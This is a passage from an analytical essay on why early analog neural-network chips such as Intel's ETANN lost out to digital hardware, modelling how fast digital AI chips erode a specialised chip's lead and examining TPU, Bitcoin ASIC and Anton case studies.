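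Storing weights as analog charge did not save Intel's ETANN chip any space, because the chip had a separate multiplier for every weight. The Adaptive Solutions chip instead had 64 processors that worked through weights stored in ordinary digital memory. Kramer, Sin and colleagues had called Intel's design the densest neural network so far, but in Holler's table each ETANN weight takes up about 2,000 square micrometres, against 1,400 for each 8-bit weight on the digital chip. The areas would have been about equal if both companies had used the same generation of manufacturing.

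Holler compared the chips of the time to "supersonic slugs" and did not expect them to become a big business soon. His assessment is more convincing because he had an interest in promoting ETANN.

### What people used ETANN for

None of the nine chips had yet been proven in a real application when Holler compared them. Intel had no obvious use in mind either. Someone there told the columnist John Dvorak that "nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing," according to The Chip Letter.

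The most promising use was in particle physics. Detectors at an accelerator record far more collisions than researchers can store, so fast electronics, called a trigger, must decide within microseconds which ones to keep. Lindsey's team, at Fermilab near Chicago, used ETANN to trace a charged particle's path through a drift chamber, a gas-filled detector with high-voltage wires. The time electrons take to reach a wire shows how far away the particle passed. The chip received these times as voltages and output the position and angle of the track. In an early test with a three-layer chamber and cosmic rays, its positions agreed with conventional calculations to within about 0.85 millimetres. The trigger then in use at Fermilab's D0 experiment was accurate to about 5 centimetres.

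In *Real time track finding in a drift chamber with a VLSI neural network*, Lindsey, Denby and colleagues used ETANN to locate particle tracks. The task suited the chip unusually well because the inputs were already analog, the network was small and fixed, and the answer had to arrive in microseconds. Even so, the team had to feed each timing signal in twice because the largest allowed weight was too small. A single output neuron also gave the position too imprecisely, so they used 32, each representing a strip 0.625 centimetres wide. In simulations, this was two to three times as accurate. They believed theirs was the first use of a neural chip on a working particle detector, but it was a test setup, and they only hoped to install the chip in D0.

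The composer David Tudor used ETANN in a music synthesizer, which he and Takehisa Kosugi played at the Paris Opera in November 1992. The neurons' outputs fed back into their inputs, so the chip oscillated and produced sounds like drums, birds and engines. Thorson, Warthman and Holler report in *A NEURAL-NETWORK AUDIO SYNTHESIZER* (1993) that noise was a problem when they passed outside music through the chip. They solved it by wiring each signal to nine inputs instead of one, which made the signal nine times stronger while the noise stayed the same, a gain of about three bits of precision. When the synthesizer generated its own sounds, the noise was useful because it made them less predictable.

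At least one military project tried to base a missile seeker on ETANN, according to the Computer History Museum. Neither the museum nor WikiChip gives a date or reason for the chip's end. In their 1993 article, Thorson and colleagues predicted that within a decade there would probably be more neural networks in hardware than in software. Clark Lindsey, who had tested ETANN at Fermilab, wrote in a later review of the field, *Neural Networks in Hardware*, that ordinary computers improved so much that software succeeded in a number of applications, while specialised neural hardware had only modest commercial success.

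### Synaptics

Synaptics usually names Mead and Federico Faggin, a co-inventor of the microprocessor, as its founders. Faggin gave a more complicated account in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Federico Faggin* (2006). A venture capitalist, Kevin Kinsella, started the company in 1986 around a neurobiologist's theory of learning and called it Meno. Faggin joined as a consultant and co-founder, and recruited Mead to work one day a week. In early 1987 the company still had no usable technology, so Faggin told the investors to either fund several years of research or close the company, and they chose to fund the research.

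Synaptics later built a chip that read the characters along the bottom of a cheque. It combined an image sensor, two neural networks and other analog circuits, and worked with a small digital controller. Faggin says it reached "five-9 accuracy", presumably 99.999%. But banks already had magnetic readers for these characters, and Bob Miller, the engineer who led the early touchpad work, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert “Bob” Miller* (2015) that the optical reader wasn't competitive enough to displace them. Still, Tech Monitor reported when the touchpad launched that Verifone was already using Synaptics' neural chips in its cheque verifiers.

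Around 1992 or 1993, Faggin decided that analog computation was the wrong approach. Digital chips had improved so much that software could now run the algorithms Synaptics had developed. Changing an analog design meant making a new chip, and analog designers were harder to find than programmers. Mead was unhappy with the decision. Faggin was defending his own choice when he told this story, but Miller, who joined in 1991, also remembers a company with technologies "looking for a problem to solve".

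The touchpad came about because Faggin, as a director of Logitech, had noticed that the trackballs in early laptops picked up grease from users' fingers and skipped. In late 1991 Miller showed the Synaptics board a grid of ten wires, with amplifiers that measured the charge on each wire and lights that brightened or dimmed as a finger moved across the grid. Logitech agreed to buy a chip based on this idea, but later offered so little for it that Faggin resigned from its board and Synaptics made the touchpad itself. Synaptics launched it in November 1994, six months after Apple brought out a laptop with another inventor's touchpad, and was profitable by the following August.

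Synaptics's touchpad used an analog chip to sense the finger and a digital microcontroller to run the firmware. Faggin told the Computer History Museum that the company survived because it could change this firmware quickly. Customers' fingers caused problems nobody had predicted, and Synaptics could not have redesigned the analog chip fast enough to fix them. It therefore kept analog circuits where the signal was analog and moved to digital wherever the design might have to change.

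### Was analog the problem?

Digital neural chips had more memory than analog ones, adjustable precision and no drift, but they didn't do well either. Computer Architecture Today lists CNAPS alongside neural hardware from Siemens, Philips, IBM and others, none of which established a lasting industry. Lindsey's verdict of modest success covers neural hardware in general. The failure of both kinds suggests that they had a common problem and that analog circuitry was not the main obstacle.

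The chips most likely failed for lack of demand. The Computer History Museum describes neural networks at the time as nearly a dead end for applications, because people had neither the computing power nor the understanding to use them at scale. Holler accepted in 1990 that general-purpose computers would remain critical because researchers were still changing their models quickly. A company that bought a specialised chip risked owning hardware designed for an outdated model. With so few established uses for neural networks, it also had little reason to pay for more speed.

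The episode is weaker evidence against analog than it first appears, because analog and digital neural chips never competed for a large group of customers with a settled task. Their commercial records therefore can't show which would have won. The best evidence against analog in this episode is Synaptics, which had a working product and a team committed to analog. Its engineers still concluded that software on ordinary digital chips was the better way to run their algorithms.

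ETANN showed that a company could manufacture and sell an analog neural-network chip, and that training could work around many of the chip's defects. Its lead was large over a microprocessor but only 25% over a specialised digital chip, and giving every weight its own multiplier left room for too few weights.

Demand for neural-network chips arrived in the 2010s. The museum credits Moore's law with supplying the computing power that made larger networks useful, so theAI chips of the 2010s owed their market to the same digital progress that had undercut the early neural chips. Google began developing one such chip, the digital TPU, in 2013.

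## How does a tenfold lead disappear, and how fast would it disappear now?

A lead over a rival that keeps improving lasts for a predictable number of years. Suppose a new analog chip is A times as good as the best digital chip on some measure, and digital chips double on that measure every D years. After t years the digital chips have improved by a factor of 2^(t/D). If the analog chip has stayed the same, its lead is

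A × 2^(−t/D)

The lead is gone when this falls to 1, which takes D × log2(A) years. The logarithm is the number of doublings the rival needs to catch up. For a tenfold lead, that is about 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of two years the lead lasts about 6.6 years. A hundredfold lead lasts only twice as long.

Development uses up some of those years. Engineers compare their design with the digital chips on sale when they start, but customers compare the product with the ones on sale when it launches. If development takes L years, the lead left at launch is A × 2^(−L/D). Take a tenfold lead and five years of development:

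- If digital chips double every 1.5 years, the lead left is about 1.0, so the new chip is merely level.
- If they double every 3 years, the lead left is about 3.15.

With a two-year doubling time, the company would launch with a lead of 1.8 and lose it about 20 months later.

Project Cyclone's analog machine was 3,600 to 7,800 times as fast as the digital computers used to check it, which allows a rough test of the rule. If digital speed doubled every two years, that lead would last 24 to 26 years from the project's start in 1946, ending between 1970 and 1972. Digital machines caught up somewhat later. Specialised processors were fast enough for NASA's rotor problem by 1977, and Howe's company matched analog computers on complex systems in 1985. The count should probably start a few years after 1946, and the two-year doubling time is a guess. The rule also ignores improvements in analog computers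 over the same period.

How long a lead lasts also depends on which digital chip the analog chip is compared with. With a two-year doubling time, ETANN's 140- to 400-fold lead over a microprocessor would have lasted 14 to 17 years, while its 25% lead over the digital chip from Adaptive Solutions would have lasted eight months.

### When both sides improve

If analog chips double every N years, the two rates partly cancel. The lead then lasts

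log2(A) ÷ (1/D − 1/N) years

If digital chips double in performance every two years, an analog chip's tenfold lead lasts 6.6 years if analog chips don't improve, and ten years if they double every six. If both improve at the same rate, the lead never shrinks. An analog company therefore needs to share in most of digital's progress, but doesn't need to outpace it.

Of the improvements in digital chips, smaller transistors have been the hardest for analog chips to benefit from. A digital circuit only has to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so designers can shrink its voltages and charges as long as the two stay distinct. In an analog circuit, the size of the voltage represents the number, and a smaller voltage is harder to separate from noise.

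One 1.4-fold step of Dennard scaling cuts the energy of a digital switching event to a little more than a third of its previous value. In an analog circuit, the largest possible signal also shrinks by a factor of 1.4, so the noise must shrink by the same factor to preserve precision. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate with a mean square of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Reducing the fluctuation by a factor of 1.4 therefore requires twice the capacitance. The energy needed to charge the capacitor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Since the capacitance doubles and the voltage squared halves, the analog circuit saves no energy.

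Dave Robertson, a product line director at the chip maker Analog Devices, described the same problem in eeNews Europe's *Moore’s Law*, an interview for the law's fiftieth anniversary. Once chip features shrank below half a micrometre, each new generation lowered the supply voltage, and reducing the noise to compensate took "a LOT more power". But Robertson added that noise does not limit most of the circuitry, even in high-performance chips that mix analog and digital parts. Those chips still became more efficient, but more slowly than purely digital ones.

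Another obstacle is mismatch, the slight variation between supposedly identical transistors that spoiled the first silicon retina. Mismatch partly averages out over a larger transistor, and is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the transistor's area. To halve it, a designer has to make the transistor four times as large, which gives up the benefit of a manufacturing process that could have made it smaller.

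Some newer designs avoid much of this by adding up charge on metal capacitors, whose dimensions manufacturers control very precisely. Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), in *SMART-AIMC*, consider the noise problem largely overcome in such designs. They see the converter at the edge of the array as the main bottleneck, because its energy use rises exponentially with its resolution. Chen and Verma are affiliated with EnCharge AI, which develops such chips.

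Falling voltages probably hurt analog less now than they did in the 1990s, because voltages have nearly stopped falling. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the supply voltage of current processors at roughly 0.7 volts and cite an industry roadmap that projects 0.6. (CMOS is the transistor technology of nearly all digital chips.)

### How fast digital AI chips are improving

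The energy efficiency of computers in general has improved more slowly since around 2000. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

Estimates of how long AI chips take to double their energy efficiency vary. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Epoch AI's later *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years for the leading chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.57 years for Nvidia's best GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025, using peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and rated power.

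The shorter estimates include some gains that Nvidia could make only once. Its GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years, and their estimate counts the switch to 16-bit as progress. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step. The figures below show the effect chip by chip. The first four come from *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025), the H100's from Epoch AI, and the B200's from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026).

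| Year | Nvidia GPU | Peak 16-bit operations per joule (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | K20X | 0.016 (32-bit) |
| 2016 | P100 | 0.071 |
| 2017 | V100 | 0.36 |
| 2020 | A100 | 0.78 |
| 2022 | H100 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | B200 | 2.3 |

Efficiency rose fivefold between 2016 and 2017, then 6.4-fold over the next seven years. During those seven years it doubled every 2.6 years on average, about the same rate as for computers in general since 2000.

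The newest generation may not have improved at all on this measure. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reached customers in 2026. Nvidia rates a site with 40,000 of them at 160 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, or 4,000 trillion operations per second for each GPU. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, the company raised the chip's power rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At 2.3 kilowatts, the Rubin does 1.7 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, fewer than the B200. At 1.8 kilowatts, the two would be about equal. The chip may draw less than its rated maximum on 16-bit work, but these figures don't suggest a large gain.

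Nvidia put its effort into shorter numbers instead. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, an unofficial analysis in Korean, explains that the Rubin chip's tensor cores doubled in width only for 4-bit and 8-bit formats. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Rubin has 62% more transistors than the GB300, the latest version of Blackwell, so 16-bit speed has risen about as much as the number of transistors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports that Rubin performs 50,000 trillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, against up to 10,000 trillion for Blackwell.

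Progress looks faster if it includes the move to shorter number formats. *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that the energy for a 16-bit operation fell by 31% a year from 2016 to 2024, halving every 1.9 years. At the lowest precision each GPU supported, the energy per operation fell by about 42% a year, halving every 1.3 years.

Performance per dollar has also risen quickly, though unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations by their bit width, so switching to 4-bit numbers doesn't inflate it. Almost all of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Blackwell; before that, performance per dollar grew 6% a year. The doubling time is uncertain because the estimate relies on twelve quarters of data with one big jump, and Epoch AI gives a range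 of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

The table below applies the rule to these rates, for an analog chip that starts ten times ahead and doesn't improve.

| Measure and period | Source | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold lead lasts (years) | Lead left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per joule at lowest precision, 2016–2024 | *To Store or To Regenerate?* | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| 16-bit operations per watt, top Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 1.57 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
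| Performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips, to 2024 | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| 16-bit operations per joule, V100 to B200, 2017–2024 | calculated above | 2.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt, top Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 3.92 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a GPU can read its external memory, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that it could keep GPUs from reaching their peak speeds. A lead over GPUs in moving data would therefore last longer than a lead in multiplying.

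### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

From the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022, the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU rose from about 4 to 4,000 trillion operations per second. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, splits the gain into four factors, which multiply to 1,000:

- shorter number formats: about 16
- more complex instructions: about 12.5
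- better manufacturing: about 2.5
- sparsity: about 2

Shorter number formats contributed so much because the energy a multiplier uses grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, compared with 0.2 for two 8-bit integers.

Complex instructions reduce a GPU's overhead relative to the arithmetic it does. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. If the instruction is a single 16-bit multiply-accumulate, the arithmetic uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. One of the later tensor-core instructions uses 160 picojoules for arithmetic, with about the same overhead.

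Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's hardware can do this if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles the peak speed. Developers have to prune their networks to fit that pattern, so not every user gets the benefit.

Manufacturing contributed surprisingly little to the gain. Nvidia moved from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre technology over the decade, and Dally credits this with a factor of 2.5. At that rate, the gain from manufacturing doubles every 7.6 years and would take 25 years to erase a tenfold lead. The Next Platform divides the rest of the gain differently, attributing a factor of 4 to precision and 100 to architecture, but gives the same 2.5 for manufacturing and clock speed.

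An analog chip that gained nothing from better manufacturing would have fallen behind by only a factor of 2.5 in ten years as a result, so the old argument that analog loses because it can't exploit smaller transistors is weak for this period. The remaining factor of 400 came from design changes, some of which an analog company could also have made. Shorter number formats, for example, save energy in analog arrays too.

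The thousandfold figure also overstates how quickly digital chips would erode a lead in energy efficiency. The H100 draws 700 watts, about three times as much as the K20X, so operations per joule rose by a factor of roughly 300.

### What is left

Most of these sources can provide little further improvement. Instruction overhead already uses less than a fifth as much energy as the arithmetic it accompanies, so removing it completely would save less than a fifth of the energy. Dally hoped to gain more from sparsity by skipping zeros in the data as well as in the weights, and by using networks with fewer nonzero weights.

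In 2023 one large step remained in shrinking number formats, from 8 bits to 4. Four bits give only 16 levels, and spreading them over the whole range of values loses the small ones. The Next Platform quotes Dally as warning that accuracy would "drop precipitously". Nvidia's researchers instead gave each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that the 16 levels cover only that group's range. A test chip using this method reached 95.6 TOPS/W, against 9 for the H100 at 8 bits. The comparison favors the test chip, which was tiny, ran at a very low voltage, and worked on matrices that were half zeros.

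Nvidia has since taken that step in its products. Blackwell introduced hardware for 4-bit formats with shared scale factors in 2024, and the speeds Nvidia advertises for the Rubin depend on one of them. Halving the length of a number twice more would leave a single bit, and a 2-bit number can take only four values. Chen and colleagues describe the further gains from shortening numbers as "rapidly diminishing". They have an interest in saying so, but Del Sozzo and colleagues, who don't sell analog chips, also think it implausible that numbers can keep getting shorter. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that "Huang's law", an optimistic account of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives nearly twice the true rate because it mixes formats of different lengths.

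Analog designers can't easily copy the shared scale factors at the output of an array. The supply voltage fixes the range of the sums there, and Chen and colleagues note that rescaling the sums before conversion adds a lot of noise. A digital chip can adjust the range of its numbers with little overhead before it rounds them.

Manufacturing has also become a weaker source of cheap computing. For decades, each generation put more transistors on a wafer for little extra money, so the cost of a transistor fell. Hutcheson, a chip-industry analyst who had defended Moore's law for over 40 years, declares in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that part of the law is finished, because the cost of a given area of wafer now rises faster than the number of transistors on it. Companies can still buy better transistors, but each one costs more.

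On-chip memory cells have also stopped shrinking. The standard memory cell of TSMC, which manufactures the Rubin, occupied 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre process and was no smaller in the mainstream version of its 3-nanometre process. This does little to help analog chips that store their weights in the same kind of cell, but it helps designs based on flash or other dense memories more, because they could hold more weights in the same area.

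Wires also slow gains in the energy efficiency of digital chips. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of a centimetre of on-chip wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022, and the industry roadmap shows no decrease over the following 15 years. Charging the wires in a modern processor probably takes more energy than switching the transistors. Shorter wires would take less energy to charge, but the spacing between transistors is projected to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

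### How far digital chips could still go

Ho and colleagues, who were all at Epoch AI, also estimated where the improvement must end. They modelled the energy of a 4-bit operation as the sum of two parts:

- transistors: energy per switching event × number of switching events
- wires: capacitance per unit length × average wire length × number of wires × voltage squared

For each quantity, they chose a range of values that a highly optimised future chip might reach. They put the minimum energy a transistor needs to hold a bit reliably against heat between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in a given operation, but control circuits could raise this to 3,000. For the wires, they allowed voltages down to 0.1 volts and capacitance down to a tenth of the current value. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and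 calculated the efficiency for each draw.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations, since a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of the number of bits. This leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100, though they consider the true limit as likely to be higher as lower. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

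The B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 at 16 bits, which leaves room for about a 130-fold improvement, or seven doublings, before the estimated limit. These would take 14 years at two years each, or about 18 at 2.6 years each. The limit can also be compared with the Rubin's 4-bit speed. The chip does 50,000 trillion operations per second at 2.3 kilowatts, or 22 trillion per joule, which is about 1/220 of the limit. The two comparisons differ because GPUs usually gain a factor of two when the numbers get half as long, while converting the limit from 16 bits to 4 assumes a factor of four.

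A 130-fold improvement would be enough to erase a tenfold lead twice. But the limit describes what might be physically possible, and nobody knows how to make many of the improvements needed to reach it, such as wires with a tenth of the capacitance. Mead's 1990 estimate of the remaining room for improvement was much lower and turned out far too pessimistic, which is a reason to distrust any such limit. Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to conventional digital processors. It excludes analog circuits, in-memory computing, computing with light, and reversible logic, which tries to recover the energy of each switching event.

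### Has the rival slowed down?

This evidence could mean that digital chips have lost the rapid improvement that defeated earlier analog machines. At a fixed 16 bits, efficiency has doubled only every 2.6 years since 2017 and hardly improved in the latest generation. Shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper. Using fewer bits per number brought the largest gains of the past decade, but the bit count can be halved only twice more. The Rubin also gets part of its speed by using more power.

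Nvidia's own measurements support the opposite reading. In July 2026 the company said its new rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 version of the previous rack, at about a tenth of the cost per token (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an Nvidia blog post (Koparkar, 2026), reported up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 version, which had reached up to 15 times that of the H100's generation.

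A rival that can improve tenfold in one generation can erase a tenfold lead in that time. But Nvidia's figures should be discounted considerably. The 30-fold result is the best case, for one language model working on recorded coding sessions, and an outside firm had yet to review it. It is also three times the July figure, even though the comparison is with the GB300, the stronger of the two older systems, so the choice of workload must matter a great deal.

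More efficient arithmetic accounts for only a small part of the gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU on which the GB300 is based, at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 1.1 kilowatts, or 12.7 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's ratings put the Rubin at 15 trillion per joule for training and 22 trillion for inference. Peak operations per joule therefore rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, while Nvidia reports up to 30 times as much useful work.

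The rest presumably comes from keeping the arithmetic units busy, for which Koparkar lists several methods. One set of GPUs reads the user's input while another writes the answer. The system splits a large network across many GPUs with fast links between them. It also stores the results of earlier steps, so that an AI agent with hundreds of thousands of tokens of history doesn't have to recompute them. The Rubin's faster memory helps too, since GPUs often wait for data.

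Some of this progress requires no new chip. Dally's talk includes results from MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed tests, in which software alone made existing A100 GPUs up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years. A simple comparison of chips misses this improvement. Customers who already own the GPUs get it for free, and an analog company has to compete with it.

Both readings can be right, because arithmetic on digital chips is improving more slowly than it did while complete digital systems are still improving fast. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt gives Dally's explanation of the change: engineers a generation ago could rely on physics to make chips faster, but now they must invent and validate new ingredients for each processor. Such invention is a less dependable source of progress, and Dally's research group alone had more than 300 people working on it.

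The slower improvement in digital arithmetic helps analog hardware only if customers are paying for arithmetic. Suppose a company wants a threefold lead in energy per operation when it launches in five years. If the efficiency of digital arithmetic keeps doubling every 2.6 years, the company's design has to be 11 times as efficient as today's chips. With the 1.57-year doubling time from Del Sozzo and colleagues, it has to be 27 times as efficient. If customers instead compare tokens per megawatt, the company also has to match Nvidia's networking, caching and software. Much of that would work with analog chips, but Nvidia already has it and a new company would have to build it.

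## When has special-purpose hardware kept its lead, and does AI meet the same conditions?

A specialised chip has to keep its lead long enough to repay its design cost. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) modelled this trade-off to calculate how many chips of a specialised design have to be sold. They had digital chips in mind, but the model doesn't depend on how a chip represents numbers.

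### How many chips does a specialist have to sell?

The buyer in the model has a fixed sum to spend, either on one specialised chip or on a series of universal chips (general-purpose processors like those in PCs), each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more work in total over the years that the money would otherwise cover. The model needs these quantities:

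- S: the specialised chip's speed divided by the speed of the first universal chip
- λ: the yearly improvement in universal chips
- m: how long a buyer keeps a universal chip, about 4 years
- κ: the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind, about $50
- F: the fixed cost of the specialised design, about $30 million on older manufacturing technology
- N: the number of specialised chips made

A universal chip also carries about $50 of its maker's fixed costs, so it costs $100 in all. A specialised chip costs κ + F/N. If both makers add the same markup, the price of one specialised chip buys enough universal chips to last

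T = m × (κ + F/N) ÷ 2κ years

The two choices break even when

S = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + λ))

The right-hand side is the average speed of the universal chips over those T years, with the first one counted as 1.

If a specialised design sells 167,000 chips, each chip costs $230, including $180 of the fixed cost. The same money would buy 2.3 universal chips, enough to last 9.2 years. If universal chips improve by 48% a year, they are about 37 times as fast at the end of that period as at the start, and their average speed is about 10 times the starting speed. A specialised chip that starts out ten times as fast as a universal one therefore just breaks even.

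Thompson and Spanuth give these break-even volumes for two rates of progress. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated both rates from processor prices, adjusted for quality.

| Lead of the specialised chip | Universal chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Universal chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

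The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks. With 27,000 chips, each one costs as much as 11.6 universal chips, so the model compares the two choices over 46 years, far longer than anyone keeps a chip. If the work can be split among several processors, a more realistic alternative is to buy ten universal chips today for $1,000. The specialised chip is then cheaper if its share of the fixed cost is below $950, which takes about 32,000 chips, close to the model's 27,000. For a twofold lead, the same method gives 200,000 chips instead of 81,000, so the model probably underestimates how many chips are needed when the lead is small.

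Break-even volumes rise in proportion to the fixed cost. A design on leading-edge technology cost about $80 million in 2018, which would multiply every figure in the table by 2.7. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million, but rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office adds about $500 million. With the extra $500 million, a special-purpose chip with a tenfold lead over fast-improving chips would need to sell about three million units to break even.

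### A market that pays for its own progress

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip. Intel instead designed a general-purpose processor that software could turn into a calculator, which meant Intel could also sell it for other uses. Thompson and Spanuth see this as the start of a cycle in which sales pay for a better chip, the better chip attracts new kinds of buyer, and their purchases pay for the next improvement. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in a single decade, which no maker of a niche processor could have matched. In 1977 the AP-120B array processor had the same advantage over hybrid computers on a smaller scale.

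Thompson and Spanuth argue that the cycle has reversed for PC processors. The cost of a leading-edge factory rose 11% a year for 25 years, to about $7 billion, while the chip market grew 5% a year. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by 2014–16. Slower progress makes specialised chips more attractive, and buyers who switch to them stop funding improvements to PC processors, which slows progress further.

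Their main example of buyers leaving ordinary processors was deep learning, which moved to GPUs. A newcomer now has to beat the GPU, which has the broad market whose sales pay for improvement. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, almost the same as the 48% in the PC's best years. A company planning an AI chip should therefore use the middle column of the table, even though the slowdown in ordinary processors is often cited as its opportunity.

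### Google's first TPU

Google's engineers had discussed special-purpose hardware since 2006 but decided against it, because the few programs that needed it could run at almost no cost on spare capacity in the company's data centres. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centres. The company then designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU used in the same data centres. On six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the other chips and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per second per watt.

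Much of the lead came from putting 65,536 small 8-bit multipliers on one chip and leaving out nearly everything else. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip's area. The K80 had no comparable 8-bit mode, and Google ran it at its lower clock speed because the servers could not supply enough power and cooling for the higher one.

Google expected to build fewer than 10,000 TPU chips but built more than 100,000 (Gartenberg, 2024, *TPU transformation*). By Thompson and Spanuth's formula, Google would have lost money on its original plan, because a chip with a 15- to 30-fold lead needs a run of about 20,000 to break even, even when universal chips improve slowly. The formula is probably wrong here because it assumes a universal chip that costs $100 to make, while Google's alternative was to fill new buildings with expensive servers.

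Nvidia eventually overtook the first TPU in energy efficiency. The TPU did at most 1.2 trillion 8-bit operations per joule at its rated power, and Nvidia's H100 reached about 2.8 trillion in 2022, not counting the gain from sparsity. Google stayed competitive by designing new versions, but its lead still shrank. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) found that the fourth version was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and used 1.3 to 1.9 times less power. The maker of a general-purpose chip can adopt a specialist's best idea if enough of its customers want it, and Nvidia had added its own circuits for multiplying matrices between the K80 and the A100.

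### Bitcoin chips

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that gives a small enough result when they apply a fixed function, SHA-256, twice to a block of transactions. The only practical method is trial and error. Each trial is independent, needs almost no memory, and follows the same steps, so the task is nearly ideal for a specialised chip.

Taylor (2017) traced Bitcoin mining hardware from ordinary processors, which reached 33 million trials per second, to GPUs, which reached 675 million, and then to custom chips from January 2013. An early custom miner from Butterfly Labs did 4.5 billion trials per second on 30 watts, even though its chips used at least four times as much power as the company had planned. It did about 44 times as many trials per joule as a good GPU, which used about 200 watts. By 2017, Bitmain's Antminer S9 did about 3,000 times as many trials per joule as the GPU.

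The fixed cost was small because the first designs used old manufacturing technology. Masks, the patterned plates used to print a chip, cost Butterfly Labs about $500,000. If that were the whole fixed cost, the model's break-even volume for a tenfold lead would fall from 167,000 to about 2,800. Customers also paid in advance. The blogger mrb reports that Avalon, a two-man project, pre-sold 300 machines at $1,300 each, enough to cover development costs of $200,000 to $300,000.

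In July 2017, Bitcoin miners would have been running about 84 million custom chips if every machine in the network had been an Antminer S9, which has 189 chips. Custom chips drove GPUs out of Bitcoin mining and kept them out, but each new generation made the previous one unprofitable. Taylor calculates that, at the average rate at which mining became harder, a machine earned more than half of its lifetime income in its first three months. Butterfly Labs took nearly a year to clear its orders, and its customers' main problem was competition from other miners' custom chips.

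### Anton

D. E. Shaw Research builds the Anton supercomputers to simulate how proteins and drug molecules move. Each machine calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. Each step covers a few femtoseconds (quadrillionths of a second), so simulating a millisecond takes hundreds of billions of steps, one after another. Adding ordinary processors soon stops speeding up the simulation, because they spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

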